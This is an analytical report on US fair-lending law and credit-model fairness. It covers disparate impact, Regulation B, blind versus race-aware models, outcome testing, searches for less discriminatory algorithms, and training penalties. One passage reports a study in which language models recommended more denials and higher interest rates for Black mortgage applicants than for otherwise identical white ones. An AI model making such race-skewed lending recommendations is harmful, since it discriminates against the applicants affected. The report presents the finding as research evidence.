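The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and other loans secured by one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not change the Court's interpretation of the Act.

If the lender with an AIR of 0.70 makes mortgages, an applicant can therefore still use the Fair Housing Act to require it to justify its model, but applicants for credit cards or car loans cannot use the Act. The Act also protects different characteristics: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and having children in the household, but not age or marital status. A blind mortgage model that disadvantages unmarried applicants would usually fall outside it.

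The *Inclusive Communities* decision allows disparate-impact claims only if the plaintiff points to a policy that caused the statistical gap. The Court included this requirement partly to keep defendants from adopting racial quotas to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### State rules and the Earnest settlement

State law matters most for loans that the Fair Housing Act does not cover. According to the NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. The NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026.

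New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association claims that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The conflict is real if a lender can narrow its gap only by giving applicants from different groups different cutoffs, which Regulation B prohibits. The conflict is less clear if the lender can replace one blind model with another, as in the example with an AIR of 0.82. The lender would have to look at results by race to choose the new model, but would not use any applicant's race in a decision. The association's argument may also be too broad. Mortgage lenders already face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a court that accepted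 the argument in full would cast doubt on federal law as well as New Jersey's.

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and objected to two of the models' inputs.

Earnest's model used the cohort default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which is the share of its former students who default on their federal loans within a few years of starting repayment. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The rate is neutral and plausibly related to credit risk. But it describes a college's borrowers as a group, including those who dropped out, while someone refinancing a loan often has a degree,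 a job and a repayment record. Under the effects test, Earnest would have had to show that the rate still helped predict default once its model had the applicant's own income and credit history. If it did not, removing it would have been an obvious alternative with less disparate impact.

The other input was immigration status. Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, which the attorney general said created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Regulation B permits lenders to consider immigration status, but a state can still object to a rule that automatically rejects applicants on that basis alone.

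Earnest agreed to test its models and strengthen its oversight of them. The case settled, so no court decided whether either practice was illegal. The attorney general had relied on both the federal credit law and the state's consumer protection law. A similar federal claim would be much harder to bring under the new Regulation B, because the cohort default rate could exclude Black or Hispanic applicants even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

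## The case for blind models and the conditions under which they work

Regulation B now controls a credit model's inputs much more strictly than its outputs. Many researchers would prefer the opposite, but there are serious arguments for controlling inputs, and some of them hold even if blind models produce unequal or inaccurate results.

### Judging people by their group

The moral argument for blind models is that nobody should get worse credit terms because of how other people of the same race or sex have behaved. A model that uses race can give borrowers worse terms for that reason, so on this argument lenders should not use one. Most of the online workers whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed thought it unfair to use race even if it made predictions more accurate, which suggests that many people hold a similar view.

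If the premise covered every kind of group, it would rule out all credit models, because they all judge applicants by how similar people have repaid. A careful renter, for example, gets a worse score because other renters defaulted. Defenders of blind models therefore need to explain why race is different from renting. They can point out that nobody chooses their race, that governments and lenders used it for generations to exclude people, and that scoring Black borrowers as worse risks because they are Black could feed prejudice elsewhere. These reasons support a ban on using race even if it predicts default. They apply less well to age, since the young people a model penalizes will grow older.

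The weaker premise is that removing race stops a model from judging people by their group. A blind model can still do so through proxies. If it ignores sex, it can also overstate women's risk, because men with the same record default more often. Gillis adds that when the law makes lenders treat people with different risks the same, one group may subsidize another, which makes antidiscrimination law harder to distinguish from affirmative action. A society may choose to share costs this way, but the result is not neutral between groups.

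### Misuse and enforcement

A lender allowed to use race to predict default could also use it to turn people away or overcharge them, and a regulator would struggle to tell these uses apart. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real loan applications after changing the applicants' race and credit scores. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Hiding race from the models would have removed the cue that the researchers varied.

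Gillis replies that an ordinary algorithm gives weight to race only if race helps predict the outcome, which rules out arbitrary use. This is reassuring only if the lender has chosen the right outcome to predict. A lender could train a model to predict how much an applicant will pay before going elsewhere, and race might help predict that too. A ban on using race doesn't stop a determined lender from estimating it or choosing a stand-in for it, but it makes misuse harder and leaves evidence of intent.

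An input ban is also easy to state and check. Gillis accepts that it works better for computers than for people in this respect. A loan officer who has met an applicant cannot forget what she looks like, whereas a company can guarantee that its model never receives her race. A regulator can verify this if the company has documented the model's inputs, and the company can tell whether it complies before it makes any loans. But neither can infer much from compliance about how the model will treat different groups.

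### Constitutional limits

A law that required lenders to use race would be subject to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which restricts governments but not private banks. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to racial classifications, which means the government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts apply a less demanding test to sex and a very lenient one to age, so this argument mainly concerns race and national origin.

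Legal scholars whom Gillis cites disagree about how far these limits reach. Mark MacCarthy expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to group variables in algorithms even when they are meant to reduce disparities. Deborah Hellman argues that using race to work out which other traits predict crime may not be disparate treatment. Jason Bent thinks voluntary "algorithmic affirmative action" should survive *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Court based its decision on employment law, not the Constitution. In 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a rule requiring lenders to use race would be harder to defend now than when Gillis wrote.

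This is a strong argument against requiring aware models, but it does not show that blind models are fair. It is a much weaker argument against measuring the results of blind models, because a regulator can compare prices by race without anyone's race affecting the price they pay.

### The input fallacy

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis argues that lawyers and regulators still rely on an outdated method designed for loan officers and short application forms. She considers three ways to control a model's inputs and finds that none reliably achieves its purpose.

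The simplest approach to fairness in credit models is to exclude protected attributes. Using mortgage data from Boston, Gillis predicted whether applicants were older than the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, and their marital status with an AUC of 0.90, from the other variables. A model predicting default would not necessarily use the information those variables contain about age and marital status.

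Excluding a protected attribute can also widen disparities. In Gillis's example, ability is equally common in every racial group and predicts repayment, but lenders can see only whether someone went to college. Minority applicants face discrimination in admissions, so not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for them. Suppose that half of each group has high ability and defaults at 4%, while the other half defaults at 12%. In the majority, 80% of high-ability people and 20% of the rest go to college. In the minority, the figures are 40% and 10%. Both groups default at 8% overall. If the majority makes up 80% of applicants, an accurate blind model predicts an average default rate of 7.8% for majority applicants and 8.9% for minority applicants. A model that also used race would predict 8% for both.

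A stricter approach also excludes proxies. Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close, and it shrank partly because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone a score closer to the average.

The strictest approach allows only inputs that a regulator or the lender has approved in advance. In Gillis's simulation, limiting the model to a short list of traditional inputs made its predictions less accurate. Such a list could also exclude people without credit records, whom a lender might otherwise assess by their rent payments.

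All this rests on a distinction between two kinds of bias in the data. "Biased world" inputs accurately record a disadvantage, such as low pay caused by discrimination at work. "Biased measurement" inputs, such as a credit score that counts mortgage payments but not rent, misrepresent the borrower. More data and better algorithms may widen disparities from the first kind and narrow those from the second. Regulators cannot tell from a list of inputs which effect will be larger, so Gillis concludes that they have to test the results.

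Her test has three stages. First, the lender chooses its data and algorithm and settles on a pricing rule. The regulator then applies that rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender cannot tune the model to pass. Finally, the regulator examines the prices. It can check whether borrowers in similar situations pay the same, and whether the new rule widens or narrows disparities compared with some baseline. The regulator can do all this before anyone receives a loan, which was impossible when loan officers set prices case by case.

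Gillis argues convincingly that checking a model's inputs cannot replace checking its results. But she relies on simulated defaults and invented examples, which cannot show how often excluding protected attributes does serious harm. Her argument also doesn't require lifting the ban, since a regulator could forbid lenders to use race and still test their models' results.

### Objections to outcome tests

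An outcome test needs a standard, and Gillis does not give an exact one because people still disagree about what counts as discrimination. She calls who counts as "similarly situated" a normative question. A regulator that adjusts for every feature the model uses will pass any blind model, while one that adjusts for very little will fail almost any accurate model when risk differs between groups. Gillis acknowledges that adjusting for credit scores, an obvious compromise, could excuse disparities the scores create.

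Comparing a model with a baseline avoids this problem but raises others. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's comparison of its own model with a hypothetical traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Gillis thinks this kind of comparison should be central to fair-lending analysis. But approval rates can rise for every group while the gap between groups grows. If a new model raised approval rates from 60% to 78% in one group and from 42% to 50% in another, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) would fall from 0.70 to 0.64, and the regulator would still have to decide whether that was progress. Gillis also warns that today's practice is a low standard and suggests raising the baseline over time.

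The regulator must also choose which outcome to compare. Coots and colleagues chose profits because gaps in approvals and in default rates can both mislead. Whichever outcome it chooses, many lenders can only estimate applicants' race or sex. Results also change with the mix of applicants, so the same model could pass in January and fail in June. Gillis expects outcome testing to give lenders more legal certainty, but it could do so only after regulators had set thresholds and stuck to them.

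*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* defends a more sophisticated form of input control. It argues that judging a model only by its predictive accuracy is at odds with US antidiscrimination law. Its "Input Accountability Test", as Gillis explains it, splits each input into a part that predicts a legitimate target and a part that does not. If the second part correlates with a protected attribute, the lender must drop the input.

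For example, a lender might use years at an address as a sign of savings. If people with equal savings average six years at their address in one group and four in the other, the input fails the test, even though it helps predict savings. The test identifies inputs that penalize a group for reasons unrelated to the target. Gillis objects that lenders often cannot observe the target, that researchers do not know the true causes of default, and that few traditional credit inputs would pass. Applied strictly, the test might end individual pricing.

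### The conditions for equal and accurate scores

Defenders of blind models also argue that unequal results may reflect real differences in risk, and that a lender does nothing wrong by measuring those differences accurately. Whether a blind model does so depends on how the features X, the protected attribute A and default Y are related.

Suppose the blind score is accurate overall, so that it equals P(Y = 1 | X = x). Two conditions then matter:

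1. The features are independent of the attribute: P(X = x | A = a) = P(X = x). The score depends only on the features, so its distribution is the same in every group.
2. Default is independent of the attribute given the features: P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). The score is then calibrated within groups, because people with the same features carry the same risk whichever group they belong to.

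If both hold, a group's default rate is

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(X = x | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x) = P(Y = 1).

The first step averages the risk across sets of features, weighted by how common each set is in the group. The second step uses both conditions to remove *a*, which leaves the overall default rate. All groups must therefore default at the same rate, so the two conditions can't both hold where default rates differ between groups.

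Using the protected attribute does not avoid this problem, because scores with the same average in every group cannot match default rates that differ between groups. Even when default rates are equal, a blind model can give groups different average scores, as it did in the college example, where both groups defaulted at 8%.

The next table shows what happens when each condition holds or fails. The model has one feature, whether an applicant has recently paid a bill late, and groups A and B are the same size.

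| Conditions that hold | Share with a late payment (A, B) | Default risk in A (late, not late) | Default risk in B (late, not late) | Actual default rates (A, B) | Average blind scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30%, 30% | 15%, 5% | 15%, 5% | 8%, 8% | 8%, 8% |
| Only the second | 20%, 50% | 15%, 5% | 15%, 5% | 7%, 10% | 7%, 10% |
| Only the first | 30%, 30% | 15%, 5% | 20%, 10% | 8%, 13% | 10.5%, 10.5% |
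| Neither | 20%, 50% | 15%, 5% | 20%, 10% | 7%, 15% | 9.3%, 12.7% |

The argument about real differences in risk applies to the second row. Group B gets higher scores because more of its members pay late, and the scores are accurate. A regulator that insisted on equal scores would make them less accurate.

But a lender cannot tell from inputs and scores alone whether its situation matches the second row or the fourth. It also needs repayment records by group. The national data on people with the same credit score suggest that the second condition often fails. Richer data may help if race predicts repayment only because it is correlated with something unrecorded, such as wealth. Even in the second row, people in group B may pay late more often because of discrimination at work or in housing, which accurate scores do not correct.

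### Taking discretion away from people

Blind software may still be better than loan officers who can see an applicant's race. The best evidence comes from mortgages, because researchers can observe applicants' race and have found ways to separate lenders' treatment of borrowers from differences in risk.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied interest rates on loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. The companies take on the default risk and charge lenders a set price for each risk category. Any difference in the interest rates of two borrowers in the same category therefore cannot be compensation for risk. The study also covered loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

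Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equivalent risk, over $450 million a year in total. Online "FinTech" lenders had gaps similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Automation therefore seems to have narrowed the gaps in part of the market.

The earlier findings, from the 2019 working paper, were more dramatic. Minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on home-purchase loans, or about $158 in the first year on a $200,000 loan. The paper estimated that discrimination caused lenders to reject between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approvals. FinTech prices still differed by race. Bartlett and colleagues suggested that algorithms may charge more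 where competition is weak, which a model can do without receiving anyone's race.

The evidence on approvals is less secure than the evidence on prices. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data that included credit scores and concluded that differential treatment plays a smaller role in denials than earlier research suggested. In the 2024 version of their paper, they point out that Bartlett and colleagues, who found gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points in denial rates, did not account for credit scores and other key factors.

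Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each one through government underwriting software, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The software is not allowed to consider race, ethnicity or neighborhood. It recommends whether to approve a loan, but a human underwriter can overrule it. The researchers could therefore compare a blind system's recommendations with lenders' decisions on the same applications.

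Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. If they had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower, and they tended to have more debt relative to their income and to the value of the home.

The researchers then compared applicants with the same software recommendation, credit score, debts, income and other recorded characteristics. Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be rejected than white applicants, Asian applicants 1.4 points and Hispanic applicants 1 point. Lenders were more likely to reject minority applicants the software had approved, and to approve white applicants it had not. A similar study by Alicia Munnell and colleagues in the early 1990s found unexplained gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic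 applicants.

Part of the remaining gap probably reflects risks that the data did not record. The software was 1.5 points less likely to approve Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Because it does not consider race, this difference must come from something else, such as smaller cash reserves. It showed almost no such difference for Hispanic or Asian applicants. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, while the least strict had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign that lenders were applying tougher standards to unrecorded risks, and that 1 to 2 points overstates the role of discrimination.

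The fall from 8 points to 2 fits the argument that removing human discretion reduces discrimination. But the researchers attribute it to better compliance with fair-lending law, of which automated underwriting was only one part, and they found no clear evidence that FinTech lenders had smaller gaps than others. They also warn that discrimination could increase if enforcement weakened. Blind software can prevent an underwriter from treating two similar applicants differently, but in these data such treatment accounted for at most 2 points of the gap between Black and white applicants, and the software's own recommendations reproduced most of the rest.

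### Removing the attribute in four public programs

Replacing a person with a blind model differs from removing an attribute from an existing model. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested removing the attribute in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of those in need whom the model selects for help, between groups. In the original models, disparities in recall ranged from 30% to 100%.

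| Setting | Model's task | Attribute removed | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School crowdfunding, US | Find projects that will miss their funding goal | Poverty level | Improved somewhat |
| Schools, El Salvador | Find students who will drop out | Age relative to grade | Improved somewhat, with a moderate loss of precision |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Find buildings with violations | Median income | No change |
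| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Find people at risk of going to jail | Race | Somewhat worse on average |

Removing the attribute did not eliminate the disparity in any of the four settings. None of them involved credit, and only one used an attribute that Regulation B protects from lenders in every case, so the results are weak evidence of how often removal would help or hurt in lending. They do show that it can do either, even when the same researchers use the same methods. The only approaches that consistently removed the disparities set a separate cutoff for each group. They did so with no appreciable loss of accuracy, but Regulation B forbids lenders to set separate cutoffs by race or sex.

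## Using protected attributes in development but not in decisions

A lender that is not allowed to set separate cutoffs by race or sex can still compare results across groups when it chooses one formula for everyone. Before deployment, it uses recorded or estimated attributes to test the model and choose among alternatives. The deployed model does not use those attributes, so two applicants with the same features get the same score.

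Lenders rarely discuss this work in public. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed account of it, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US finance. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team, and almost all of these lenders had a procedure for testing models. The procedures varied so much that one engineer doubted they had seen any two institutions test models the same way.

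### A choice between two models

Suppose a bank's baseline model has an AUC of 0.700 and an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.78, and its fair-lending team finds another blind model with an AUC of 0.695 and an AIR of 0.86. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen defaulter than for a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so the new model ranks 5 fewer of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. AIR is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If both models approve 50% of the comparison group, the baseline approves 39% of the protected group and the new model approves 43%, which is 40 more people out of every 1,000 who apply from that group.

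The bank's modelers would object that the candidate model is worse at predicting default. Some lenders accept no loss of performance, and one vendor told Black and colleagues that modelers had called a 0.000001 change in AUC meaningful.

The fair-lending team could reply that the difference may be chance. In a test sample with 500 defaulters and 9,500 repayers, the standard error of an AUC near 0.70 is about 0.013. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.005 could still be noise. The team could also argue, as another vendor did in the interviews, that some lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, so they cannot easily call a smaller loss unacceptable when accepting it would narrow a racial gap.

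A few lenders accept alternatives that perform within 1% or 2% of the baseline, but even this may not settle the argument, because the percentage difference depends on the metric. The candidate's AUC is 0.7% lower than the baseline's, which is within both limits. But random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so credit modelers often use the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is zero for a random guess. The candidate's Gini coefficient is 0.39, which is 2.5% lower than the baseline's 0.40 and outside both limits.

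The finance department would want to compare the models' profits. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the baseline approves 890 people and the candidate approves 930. If the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan, loses $900 on a default, and 4% of the baseline's borrowers default, the baseline's profit is $53,400. The candidate is at least as profitable if no more than 4.26% of its borrowers default. AUC cannot show whether the candidate meets this limit, because AUC measures ranking across all applicants, while the difference in profit depends only on the people whom one model approves and the other rejects.

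The law has never been clear on this either. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have sometimes required an alternative to be "equally effective" and sometimes "approximately equally effective". The candidate might meet only the second standard. In practice, business executives decide. An engineer said that the fair-lending team gives advice, which an executive may reject if the business accepts the legal risk.

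### Reviewing the features

Lenders usually check the inputs for problems before they compare whole models. Reviewers remove the protected attributes and ask whether each remaining feature is sensibly connected to repayment. They may also measure each feature's correlation with a protected attribute. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of features. Red features are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

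Reviewers need no demographic data to judge whether a feature makes sense, and they can measure its correlation with group membership using only a sample of people whose group the lender has recorded or estimated. However, deleting a useful feature makes predictions less accurate. Reviewers also examine one feature at a time, so they can approve many weak proxies that together identify a group.

Sharma suggests changing a suspect feature instead of deleting it. For example, a lender might cap the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer reveal old age. His more general method trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from their other features. The lender needs protected attributes to train this model but not to use it.

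In the California census data, deleting education from a model predicting income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment kept about three-quarters of education's contribution. Before the adjustment, people recorded as "some other race" made up as much as 29% of those at a single level of the feature. Afterward, the highest share was 16%, not far above the group's share of the population. But a lender would have to explain to a rejected applicant why the model used a value different from the one in her records.

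### Dropping one feature at a time

If a model's results differ too much between groups, most of the lenders in the interviews use drop-one analysis. They remove a feature, retrain the model, record its accuracy and adverse impact ratio (AIR), and put the feature back before trying the next one. This requires repayment records and each person's recorded or estimated group. A model with 200 features must be retrained 200 times, which is quick for a scorecard but can be slow for a large neural network.

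Hurlin and colleagues provide an example of how this can fail. They used 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women, and treated fairness as a hypothesis to test. For equal approval rates, they compared the number of men and women whom a model approved and rejected with the numbers expected if sex made no difference:

test statistic = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

A model fails if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Similar tests were used for error rates and for repayment among people with comparable scores.

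The researchers tested six kinds of blind model, and at first only the neural network failed. After they changed the range of settings that software searched for the best ones, a decision tree failed almost every test, though it had passed before.

The researchers then dropped features from the failing tree. Dropping credit history, the loan's purpose or savings did not equalize approval rates enough to pass, because a retrained model can replace a missing feature with others that correlate with it. When dropping a feature worked, the model usually became much less accurate. Dropping the status of the applicant's bank account, for example, lowered the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673.

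Neutralizing the telephone feature worked better. When the researchers scored every applicant as having no telephone, the tree passed all the tests and its AUC fell only to 0.833. The feature records whether customers had a telephone registered in their own name, and Regulation B has banned the use of much the same feature since the 1970s.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of fairness in such a small sample. A model that approves about 75% of applicants could still pass with a gap of almost 6 percentage points between men and women. The researchers also trained and tested these models on the same loans, although they later repeated the exercise on a larger dataset with separate samples. The standard version of the German data contains errors, so Szepannek and Lübke (2021) used a corrected version in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*.

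### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

The decision tree that passed had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.839 for the one that failed. A lender could therefore have improved both accuracy and fairness by trying different settings. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models predict about equally well overall but treat particular people and groups differently.

In a search for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), the lender sets a minimum standard of performance and trains many models without the protected attribute, varying the features, the settings, the type of algorithm or the random numbers used in training. It discards the models that perform too poorly, measures the disparity each remaining model produces among people who were not in the training data, and picks the one with the smallest disparity. The lender uses the protected attribute only to compare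 the finished models. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described comparing thousands of models this way.

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues propose a search that takes less computation because it compares a few families of models, such as regressions and decision trees, before fine-tuning any of them. The main authors work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing over the new Regulation B. They tested the search on public mortgage data, so their models predict which applications lenders approve, not which borrowers repay.

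Critics worry that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. If training another model costs c and the lender values each unit of reduction in disparity at b, it should stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b.

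For example, a lender that spends $200 on each model and values a one-point reduction in the approval gap at $20,000 should stop once another model is expected to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The lender cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the researchers' method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough.

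On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. This weakens the objection that a search must be endless, at least for retraining the same kind of model. New data or different features might still narrow the gap further. The rule also depends on how much value the lender chooses to put on reducing disparity, and a lender that chooses a low value can stop almost at once.

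The winning model may also have been lucky in the test sample. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true approval gap, but sampling error shifts each measured gap by about 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, the candidate with the smallest measured gap will appear about 3 points fairer than it is. Candidates tested on the same people have related errors, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. The lender should therefore check the winner on people whose data was not used in the search.

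A court that compares models after deployment faces a harder version of this problem. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and every applicant in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that measurements alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm, so a court must also judge whether the alternative is reasonable, partly by asking whether it is much more complex than the original.

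They also prove that finding a fairer model that performs as well is computationally intractable in the worst case. But in their experiments, simple random searches sometimes reduced disparity on new data without hurting performance, so a lender may be able to improve on its current model without finding the best possible one.

### Adding a penalty or an adversary

A random search waits for a fairer model to turn up. Developers can instead make fairness part of training, so that the algorithm minimizes

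prediction error + λ · disparity.

When λ, the weight on the gap between groups, is zero, training minimizes only prediction error. Raising λ allows more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the second is accurate. Both methods require the protected attribute for the people in the training data, but the finished model does not receive it.

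These methods can reduce disparity more directly than a search can. An engineer who had used an adversarial method told Black and colleagues that it was far more effective than drop-one analysis. But developers must be able to change the training procedure, often in a different way for each type of model. Another drawback, according to Samad and colleagues, is the computation that retraining requires.

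Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) raised the more fundamental objection that a blind model cannot favor a group directly, so it has to favor features that are common in the group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes their example, in which a model that equalizes results for men and women favors people in academic fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields dominated by men, such as machine learning. This correction, meant to help women, leaves a woman in machine learning worse off.

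In a hypothetical example, a lender receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men and approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. Risk depends only on debt. A fairness penalty leads the model to subtract 2 percentage points from the predicted risk of people who work in health or education and add 2 points to everyone else's.

| Applicants | True risk | Women | Men | Ordinary model | Model with penalty |
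|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 300 | 400 | Approve | Approve |
| Medium debt, health or education | 9% | 70 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| Medium debt, other jobs | 9% | 30 | 80 | Approve | Reject |
| High debt, health or education | 11% | 70 | 20 | Reject | Approve |
| High debt, other jobs | 11% | 30 | 80 | Reject | Reject |
| Very high debt | 20% | 500 | 400 | Reject | Reject |

The ordinary model approves 400 women and 500 men, for an AIR of 0.80. The model with the penalty approves 440 of each, which raises the AIR to 1. But 30 women lose their loans because they don't work in mostly female occupations, and 20 men with a higher risk of default gain loans because they work in those occupations.

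Separate cutoffs for men and women could also approve 440 of each. The lender would still approve all 400 women it approved before, add 40 women with high debt and reject 60 men with medium debt. It would expect 45 defaults instead of 46. Lipton and colleagues therefore prefer open differences in treatment to hidden ones. Their reasoning is sound for a lender that has already decided to equalize approval rates, but Regulation B forbids separate cutoffs.

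A candidate model in an LDA search may have a better AIR for the same reason as the model with the penalty. Before adopting it, a lender can check who gains and loses loans within each group, and whether the features that gained weight predict default among women and men separately. If the features do not, the new model is probably using them as a stand-in for sex.

### A causal method for alternative data

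Lenders are also interested in data from outside traditional credit files, such as rent payments, education or online behavior. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) cites research linking default to anonymous email addresses and to words like "please" and "promise" in loan applications. Such data can help people with little credit history, but it can also reveal race or sex.

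Lam proposes removing features that have no causal connection with creditworthiness, such as names or taste in music, and applying the train-then-neutralize method to the rest, for example by scoring every applicant as white.

The method needs a recorded or estimated protected attribute for everyone in the training data. It also needs people from different groups who have the same feature values. For example, very few white students attend historically black colleges, so a model cannot separate the effect of attending one from the effect of race. Lam recommends removing or replacing values that occur almost entirely in one group, which leaves the lender with less information about the people who have them.

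Developers must also decide which features cause creditworthiness, and they cannot determine that from data alone. Lam acknowledges that other causes may still distort a feature's weight. For instance, students at some colleges may repay more reliably because their parents are wealthy, and controlling for race removes only part of that effect.

Szepannek and Lübke tested a different causal correction on simulated loans based on the German data. It removed unfairness without a large loss of accuracy unless the protected attribute was strongly correlated with the other features. Lenders have most reason to want the correction in that case, because the other features then act as strong proxies for the protected attribute.

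### Walls between modelers and demographic data

Many lenders do not let modelers see protected attributes, so they avoid these newer methods. One team builds the model, and a separate team holds the demographic data and tests the model. At some lenders, the modelers could not see the test results either. An engineer told Black and colleagues that modelers would learn that a model had to change but not what was wrong with it.

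Separating modelers from the testing team makes it hard for modelers to use race improperly, and lenders could tolerate the inconvenience when models were small scorecards. With more complex models, the testing team needs a long time to understand what the modelers have built, and the modelers have to guess at solutions. Some staff left their jobs out of frustration with this arrangement.

Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. One gives modelers a tool that reports a model's disparities without showing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone could run it 150 times and adjust the model until the disparity disappeared. The lender's lawyer saw that as an indirect way of getting the demographic data. At another lender, the legal team allowed engineers to use disparity as a reward in an automated search, because the protected attribute was used only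 to measure the results of each change and was not an input to the models.

### Is it disparate treatment to train with the attribute?

These walls exist because many lenders believe that using protected attributes to build a model is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree, following the legal scholar Pauline Kim. The regulators they interviewed recognized that they could not resolve the question alone.

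Those who think the practice is lawful can point out that Regulation B's bans do not mention fitting a formula to old loans. Lam adds that his method treats everyone the same regardless of race, since the lender enters the same value for every applicant.

The other side can reply that the formula determines who gets future loans, so a developer who changes its weights because of race has affected those decisions. Applying one formula to everyone is not a complete defense, because a manager who picks ZIP codes to keep out black applicants also applies the same rule to everyone, and that is disparate treatment. In the invented example, the penalty made the model use occupation as a proxy for sex. The penalty was meant to help women, but the 2026 commentary on Regulation B covers proxies designed to advantage people as well as those designed to disadvantage them.

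The answer may therefore depend on the method. Measuring a finished model's results by race is the easiest practice to defend, because it changes nobody's score. Choosing among models trained without race is also fairly easy to defend, although the lender's reason for choosing one is partly racial. A fairness penalty is harder to defend because race directly affects the model's weights. Lam's method uses race for a better reason, to prevent other features from standing in for it. But it makes race a variable in the model, and the commentary allows that only for age.

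Timing may also matter, because New Haven discarded its exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* after candidates had taken it, whereas a lender that chooses a model before anyone applies takes nothing away from a particular person. This argument is weaker if the lender is replacing a model already in use, because it will refuse some people who would have qualified under the old one.

### What the 2026 rule may do to lenders' incentives

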